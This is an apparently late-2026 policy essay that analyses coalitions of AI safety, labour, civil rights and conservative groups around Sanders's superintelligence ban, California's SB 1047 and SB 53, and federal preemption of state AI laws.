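Some critics think Sanders believes the AI industry's hype. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban and places him with the "doomers". It also mentions the contrary view that doom talk is another form of hype and that society should focus on the technology's "human-scale impact". The essay in Internazionale made a similar complaint about him in July, before he proposed any ban.

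The March bill contains some good evidence for these critics. Nine of the ten warnings in its first finding are about what business leaders have said or plan to do, and most of these leaders sell AI or invest in it. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, for example, said that AI would fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. Citing such a forecast in a bill could help companies sell AI software to employers. The finding records only that these people have issued warnings, not that they are right, but Sanders repeats their forecasts as reasons to act.

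Most of the executives' forecasts that Sanders borrowed in March, however, were about jobs. If relying on executives discredits the fear of extinction, it also discredits much of the left's case about automation, and few of the critics who want to discuss human-scale harms would accept that. By September, Sanders was relying less on predictions and more on events that outsiders had investigated. He still cited company leaders' admissions that they don't fully understand their technology, but those admissions help the companies less than the forecasts do.

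Sanders's remedy also separates him from the companies. He accepts part of their account of what AI might become, but he wants to send people to prison for building it. A critic who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy could consider that part of the bill pointless but harmless, and still welcome a department that could inspect and disconnect models. She would worry more about the vague definition and the time Congress spends on the bill.

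That last worry is the distraction argument again, and Sanders's record is a small test of it. His data centre and wealth fund bills came before the superintelligence bill. His December speech still covered present harms, but lower on the list, so a worker might reasonably feel that extinction had replaced her concerns as his top priority. Racial bias, however, hardly figured in his reasons for acting in December 2025 or in March, when extinction was still a minor theme, so extinction can't have displaced it.

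## Coalitions between AI safety, labour and civil rights groups

Sanders introduced his ban on superintelligence with only one colleague, but passing it would take a majority in Congress, and AI safety groups have too few members to put much pressure on legislators. Since 2024, these groups have looked for allies among unions, civil rights groups and conservatives. The allies usually had their own reasons for joining, which affected what the coalitions won and how long they lasted.

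### SB 1047 in California

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risk, in February 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down completely, hire outside auditors and report dangerous incidents. California's attorney general could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to "critical harm", chiefly mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

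Two sponsors of California's SB 1047, Encode and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, wanted protection against catastrophe. A third, Economic Security Project Action, campaigns against concentrated economic power and had another reason to join, because the bill would have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and small companies. The service workers' union SEIU, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women also supported the bill. Its protection for employees who reported dangers at AI companies was the part closest to unions' usual work. Actors had gone on strike in 2023 partly over digital copies of themselves, and more than a hundred film and television figures signed a letter asking Governor Newsom to approve the bill.

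The unions and the women's organisation supported the bill even though it left out their main demands, which concerned copies of actors, sexual deepfakes and dismissal by software. SAG-AFTRA could accept this because it had other bills to protect actors, and on 17 September Newsom signed two laws restricting the use of performers' digital replicas.

The safety side made its concessions to the industry. In August Wiener dropped a planned state agency for advanced models and the criminal penalties for lying to the state, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic had asked for some of these changes, and afterwards judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

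The supporters stayed together and the Democratic-controlled legislature passed the bill, but some Democrats in Congress opposed it. Zoe Lofgren, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, complained that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes and job losses. She and seven other Californian Democrats in Congress, including Ro Khanna, asked Newsom to veto it. Nancy Pelosi called the bill "ill informed".

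Lofgren was right about what SB 1047 left out, but defeating it did nothing for the people she mentioned. A separate bill, AB 2930, would have made companies check automated decision tools for discrimination. Its author shelved it at the end of August, four weeks before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Businesses that used such tools had fought AB 2930, and their opposition seems a more likely reason for its failure than competition with SB 1047 for lawmakers' attention.

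A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that Encode and the Economic Security Project's Californian arm also sponsored. It gave safety groups part of what they wanted by requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It doesn't require outside audits and, unlike SB 1047, doesn't make developers liable for a catastrophe. Labour did worse that autumn. Newsom vetoed SB 7, a union-sponsored bill to stop employers from relying entirely on software when they discipline or dismiss workers, so the unions still had no law on automated management.

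### State laws and federal preemption

Even before Newsom signed SB 53, Republicans in Congress had sought preemption, a federal law that would stop states from enforcing laws of that kind. In May 2025 the House added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to President Trump's budget bill.

Opposition to the moratorium was unusually broad, and it was an incompletely theorised agreement on a national scale, in which groups backed the same outcome for different reasons. Civil rights groups wanted states to be able to ban discriminatory software, unions wanted protection at work, and safety groups wanted rules for the most advanced models. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors defended the states' powers. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to save her state's law against cloning musicians' voices, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, campaigned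 against the moratorium on his show.

The allies gave up very little, because defeating the moratorium left each free to seek different state laws. Blackburn came closest to defecting when she agreed to a five-year version with exemptions, but she abandoned it within about a day. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The margin overstates the agreement, because Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, also voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose.

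In November 2025 Republicans were again seeking support for preempting state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They tried and failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December that set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and denied certain broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that a president can't abolish state laws, but the coalition could not block the order by winning a vote in Congress, because executive orders don't need one.

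The next attempt was harder to oppose because it offered something in return. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the bill would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, but not how people use them. AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and undergo an audit twice a year. The bill would have given safety groups a nationwide version of the compulsory audits they lost when Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

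Most of the old allies refused to support the House draft, which would preempt some state AI laws. In MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, rejects "any attempt to tie the hands of states". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that works on AI risks, also spoke of tying states' hands and called the preemption a "generational mistake". More than 130 organisations, including SEIU, Common Cause and the Center for Biological Diversity, signed a letter against the draft, according to Radio Free's *130 groups ask congress to reject ai preemption bill* (2026). In a separate letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also opposed it. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, names two technology trade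 associations among the draft's supporters.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, was one of the lawmakers who signed. In February the White House had told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to his bill on advanced AI, which then failed there. In June he beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). His win shows that a Republican can defy the White House on AI and still win a primary, though it doesn't prove that AI decided the result.

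The safety side was less united than Carson's statement suggests. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, defended the plan to rely on private auditors. The coalition then began to split when the sponsors made concessions. On 23 July they introduced the part about advanced AI as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, backed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases, a site that collects congressional press statements. Encode's general counsel called it "very much a step in the right direction", though he still saw problems (Capitol Releases). ARI objected that the new preemption had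 no end date and that companies would still make the first decision about whether to release a dangerous model.

After the sponsors narrowed the bill, states would keep control of child safety, privacy and consumer protection, so groups that worked on those subjects had less reason to keep opposing it. The states would lose some of their power over catastrophic risk, which safety groups care about most. Safety groups might still prefer one national system of audits to a handful of state laws, but if they had decided to oppose the bill, they would have had fewer allies than in June.

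The industry argues for a single rulebook mainly on cost. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, says companies that operate nationwide need consistent rules and that conflicting rules hurt small companies most. His association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but that figure depends on the association's assumptions about how quickly businesses will adopt AI. The complaint about conflicting laws is reasonable and supports passing a good national law, but a moratorium without one would only have removed state protections.

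The latest version gives the coalition most of what it asked for. Democrats won majorities in both houses in the November 2026 elections, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and any more protective state law would survive. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan, who hasn't published the full text, may go ahead without him. Someone will also have to decide whether a state law is "more protective" if, for example, it requires fewer audits than the federal law but stricter incident reports.

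On 22 November the National Governors Association, which represents governors of both parties, asked Congress to oversee national and international risks and to leave states room to protect consumers, workers and children (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). At a Washington panel on 1 December, Fiefia and EPIC's director, Alan Butler, both opposed broad preemption (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government, while Butler wants Congress to match the strongest protections states have passed.

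### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the non-profit behind the 2023 pause letter, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The proposed ban would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports developing it.

Hundreds of public figures signed the call for a ban on superintelligence. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* names among them Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster; and Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who supported Trump early on. (FLI funds Transformer's publisher.) A paragraph above the demand lists worries from which each signatory could choose, including economic obsolescence,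 lost civil liberties, national security and extinction.

The signatories gave up almost nothing by agreeing, because the statement leaves open the difficult questions of who would enforce the ban, how to measure scientific agreement, and what to do about China. Bannon could sign without accepting a treaty with Beijing, and people who want a permanent ban could sign alongside people who only want a delay.

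Futurism's *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon* objected that AI can cause chaos without reaching superintelligence, citing misinformation, illegal pornography and chatbot users who suffer mental health crises. Leaving out these harms would matter more if the statement had claimed to be a complete AI policy. Someone can sign a petition against nuclear weapons without approving of landmines, though she might reasonably complain if every petition she received was about nuclear weapons.

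In a poll FLI published with the statement, 30 per cent of American adults said superhuman AI should never be developed, and another 34 per cent wanted it only after someone had confirmed that it would be safe and controllable. No government has imposed the ban, and the leading companies have carried on. Silicon Valley had also ignored FLI's earlier pause letter, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025). The statement mainly influenced later texts. Sanders quoted it in his data centre bill in March 2026, and FLI reused its wording that month in a much longer document. The alliance behind the statement stayed together, but nobody had yet asked its members to agree on a law.

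### The Pro-Human Declaration and Assembly

In January 2026 about 90 people met at a hotel in New Orleans without knowing who else was coming. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) describes church leaders and conservative academics sitting next to union representatives. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had invited them and deliberately excluded the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs FLI's futures programme, had seen corporate interests come to dominate similar meetings. On 4 March FLI published the result as *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles. Even the least popular position had 94 per cent approval among those present.

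The organisations that signed include the American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, Progressive Democrats of America, Public Citizen, Encode, PauseAI and ControlAI, as well as the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The AFL-CIO's Tech Institute signed, but the AFL-CIO itself did not, as The Verge clarified in a correction. Surprisingly, Meredith Whittaker and Catherine Bracy also signed. Whittaker is a critic of extinction warnings, yet the text calls for a prohibition on superintelligence. Bracy had complained that the left's work on AI lacks soul.

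The coalition appealed to unions because it offered more political weight. Randi Weingarten, president of the teachers' union, told Nguyen that her members could put only limited pressure on lawmakers alone, but she thought lawmakers would get nervous if other unions, religious organisations and some conservatives joined them. She had also noticed that FLI's principles resembled her union's own rules for AI in schools. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies had a different reason. In Hardin's (2026) announcement, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, Toscano accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project" to supplant the human person and the family. Sanders would make nearly the same charge in October.

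Each group compromised on the wording. FLI exists to reduce extreme risks, but the preamble and principles don't use the word "extinction". Conservatives accepted that the prosperity AI creates should be "shared broadly" and that executives responsible for catastrophic harm should face criminal penalties. Unions got a principle that decisions about AI's role in work need democratic support, but nothing on collective bargaining. Environmentalists got nothing on electricity, water or data centres.

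FLI then brought many of these people together in public. Nearly 300 people attended the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Bannon spoke directly after Sanders. Shuler, Weingarten and Amy Kremer also spoke. Kremer's former organisation ran the Washington rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. The guests included parents whose children had killed themselves after talking to chatbots.

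Sanders and Bannon agreed that a few technology executives had too much power, but disagreed about nearly everything a government should do in response. Sanders wanted Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to restrict the exchange of chips, technology and knowledge with China and remove every Chinese national from American laboratories. A government could restrict chips while negotiating, as Sanders's bill proposes, but inspectors would struggle to check compliance with a pause if the two countries shared very little technical knowledge.

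The Assembly launched a coalition of more than 50 organisations, which plans to lobby state legislatures when they meet in January 2027. It also announced a "freeze AI" campaign with a national walkout on 20 October. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the Assembly. The Assembly may have prompted her, but AI had been in the news for weeks, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just called for a slowdown. The alliance has not yet produced a law, so it hasn't had to choose between Sanders's treaty and Bannon's expulsions.

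### The case against sharing a platform

The harshest attack came from *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026), published by the Trotskyist World Socialist Web Site. In it, Joseph Kishore accuses Sanders and the "trade union bureaucracy" of "politically legitimizing the fascist right" in order to "disorient and demobilize" a public that is turning against Trump and the whole political establishment. He argues that nobody should call an alliance "pro-human" when it includes people like Blackburn, another speaker, who has promised mass deportations "whether it takes planes, trains or starships".

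Kishore also objects to FLI's funding. FLI started with $10 million from Elon Musk in 2015 and received about $665 million in cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of Ethereum, in 2021. Kishore calls it a lobby funded by the same billionaires whom its speakers denounced as oligarchs. He adds that in 2022 FLI offered a $100,000 grant to a foundation created by Nya Dagbladet, a Swedish publication that spreads antisemitic conspiracy theories. FLI withdrew the offer before paying anything.

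The claim about motive is weak, because Sanders had been warning about loss of control for months, and a wish to stop superintelligence explains his attendance without any plan to demobilise the left. The claim about effect is more plausible. According to Kishore, FLI's Max Tegmark introduced Sanders and Bannon in nearly identical language, as if they were equally courageous. Bannon could already reach conservatives without the Assembly, but a union member who had always ignored him might listen to him on immigration after seeing him on stage with her union's president. One could test this by asking members of the unions involved what they thought of Bannon before and after such an event.

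Emily Bender, Alex Hanna and Decca Muldowney reject the alliance because they think the left and right have united behind a fantasy that suits the technology companies. Two days after the Assembly, Bender and colleagues complained of "weird Bannon-to-Bernie coalitions" in which both men talk about an AI apocalypse, and described them as part of a "Doomerist tempest" that had spread. In May, Bender and Hanna had already devoted a podcast episode to what they called Sanders's "descent into doomerism", after he hosted a panel on existential risk with Tegmark.

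This fits Sanders better than Bannon, who told the Assembly, "We're not doomers." Bannon's speech was mostly about arrogant executives and China, and someone could agree with his complaint about the executives without expecting AI to rebel. Bender and Hanna's objection would also apply to an all-socialist alliance formed to prevent extinction. Kishore objects to the people Sanders associates with, and would presumably object just as strongly if they were working together on another issue, such as rent control.

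The organisers answer that some issues matter more than who their allies are. Javorsky repeatedly heard the argument in New Orleans that people "will not have the luxury of debating all of those other issues" if they get AI wrong. Joe Allen, who used to report for Bannon's show and now works with Kremer's group Humans First, compared AI to poison in the water supply, which people oppose whatever their party.

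Javorsky's version depends on the size of the danger. If superintelligence may soon kill everyone, refusing to work with Bannon seems hard to justify. To someone who thinks it won't, Javorsky is asking immigrants and black Americans to put up with Bannon's influence because of an imaginary threat. Weingarten's argument is easier for a sceptic to accept because she wants children protected from manipulative chatbots, and conservative allies make that more likely whether or not AI could cause extinction. Her argument still doesn't settle how much legitimacy a union should give a partner in exchange. Unions and conservatives had helped to defeat the 2025 moratorium without a joint declaration or a shared stage.

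### Whether anti-discrimination demands survive

None of the declaration's 33 principles mentions discrimination, race, sex, biased software or facial recognition. The text does cover faith communities, chatbot addiction and a ban on legal personhood for AI, so lack of space can't explain the omissions. Its list of organisations doesn't include the NAACP, the ACLU or the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights.

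The alliance with the right is an obvious explanation, but texts by Democrats alone provide a useful comparison.

| Text | Political backing | Loss of control | Jobs | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Democratic author | Yes | No | No |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Left and right | Yes | Listed as a worry | No |
| Pro-Human Declaration, 2026 | Left and right | Seven principles on human control | Shared prosperity and a democratic say | No |
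| Sanders's data centre bill, March 2026 | Progressives | Yes | Main subject | "Civil rights", once |
| Sanders and Casar's superintelligence bill, September 2026 | Progressives | Main subject | No | No |

Three of these texts concentrate on the most powerful AI, and none of them deals with discrimination, regardless of who wrote them. Their narrow subject is enough to explain the omission. Comparing the two broad texts is fairer. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez made the protection of civil rights a condition for resuming construction, while the declaration has no equivalent among its 33 principles. That is consistent with the right having kept the subject out. But the difference amounts to one phrase, and the New Orleans meeting was private, so outsiders cannot tell whether conservatives rejected a principle on discrimination or no one proposed one.

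Some of the principles would still help people harmed by biased software. The declaration says that if an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to find out why and who is responsible. It also says that people should be able to correct their personal data and that companies should remain liable for what their AI does. A man arrested because of a false match could use all of these principles. But a company could disclose that its program makes far more mistakes about black women than about white men, accept responsibility for each mistake and still comply with every principle. Nor do any of the principles rule out Bannon's demand to remove workers from laboratories because of their nationality, which civil rights lawyers would recognise as discrimination.

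The preemption fight seems to suit civil rights groups better, because its partners defended the states' freedom to make laws without having to agree on which ones. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the June draft would have left general civil rights laws in force. Even so, *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front* (Brown, 2026) reported in August that advocates feared new federal policies would make it harder for states to regulate discriminatory AI.

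The coalition for states' rights protected Colorado's right to have a strong AI law, but it couldn't guarantee that the state would keep one. In 2024 Colorado passed the country's leading law against discrimination by AI, which required both developers and users of important decision software to take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled and although Congress hadn't preempted the law, Democratic Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC says the replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

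Civil rights groups could therefore ask for a more definite commitment before they join a left-right alliance, such as a principle against unequal treatment by software, worded broadly enough to include conservatives who worry about AI that discriminates against Christians. They would at least learn whether the right objects. They could also stay out of joint declarations and cooperate only on particular votes, as they did in July 2025.

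### When these coalitions have worked

The four cases contain eight attempts to achieve something.

| Attempt | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pass SB 1047, 2024 | New law | Failed: Newsom vetoed it |
| Stop the ten-year moratorium, July 2025 | Blocking | Succeeded |
| Pass SB 53, 2025 | New law | Partly succeeded: narrower than SB 1047 |
| Keep preemption out of the defence bill, late 2025 | Blocking | Succeeded |
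| Prevent preemption by executive order, December 2025 | Blocking | Failed: Trump signed the order |
| Win a prohibition on superintelligence, since October 2025 | New law | Failed so far |
| Stop the three-year preemption in the June 2026 draft | Blocking | Partly succeeded: narrower bill pending |
| Turn the declaration into law, since March 2026 | New law | Undecided |

The table contains two clear successes, two partial ones, three failures and one undecided case. This count is biased towards success, because it would leave out any alliance that collapsed before it had a name. Some of the successes may also have had other causes. For example, the senators who blocked the moratorium may have listened mainly to their own governors.

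The coalitions' two clear successes both blocked measures in Congress. Blocking a law is easier than passing one because a new law needs the approval of several people, any one of whom can stop it, as Newsom did. The moratorium and the defence amendment were also small parts of bills that Congress had to pass, so leaders could drop them to save the rest. Blocking fails when no vote is needed, as with Trump's executive order, because there are no legislators to persuade.

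The clear successes also involved measures that would have hurt each partner directly. Blackburn feared for musicians and civil rights groups feared for the victims of biased software, so neither had to accept the other's argument or wait for a favour in return. Support for SB 1047 depended more on goodwill, since the bill would have done little for most union members. Signing the October statement required even less, since celebrities and other signatories did not commit to lobbying senators.

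Concessions are the main threat to such a coalition. When Trahan and Obernolte narrowed their bill, Public Knowledge got what it wanted and changed sides, which was reasonable but weakened the others. To stay together, partners would have to agree in advance which concessions to refuse. Civil rights groups could promise to oppose any bill that stops states from making their own AI safety rules, and safety groups could promise to oppose any bill that stops states from making their own discrimination laws, but the declaration contains no such promises.

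These lessons come from a period when Republicans controlled Congress and progressives couldn't have blocked anything there alone. From January 2027, a united Democratic majority can stop preemption without Bannon's help. A ban on superintelligence would be harder to pass, because Trump could veto it and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house. Even if every Democrat voted for the ban, an override would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Unanimous Democratic support is also unlikely, given how few of the party's possible presidential candidates would discuss a halt.
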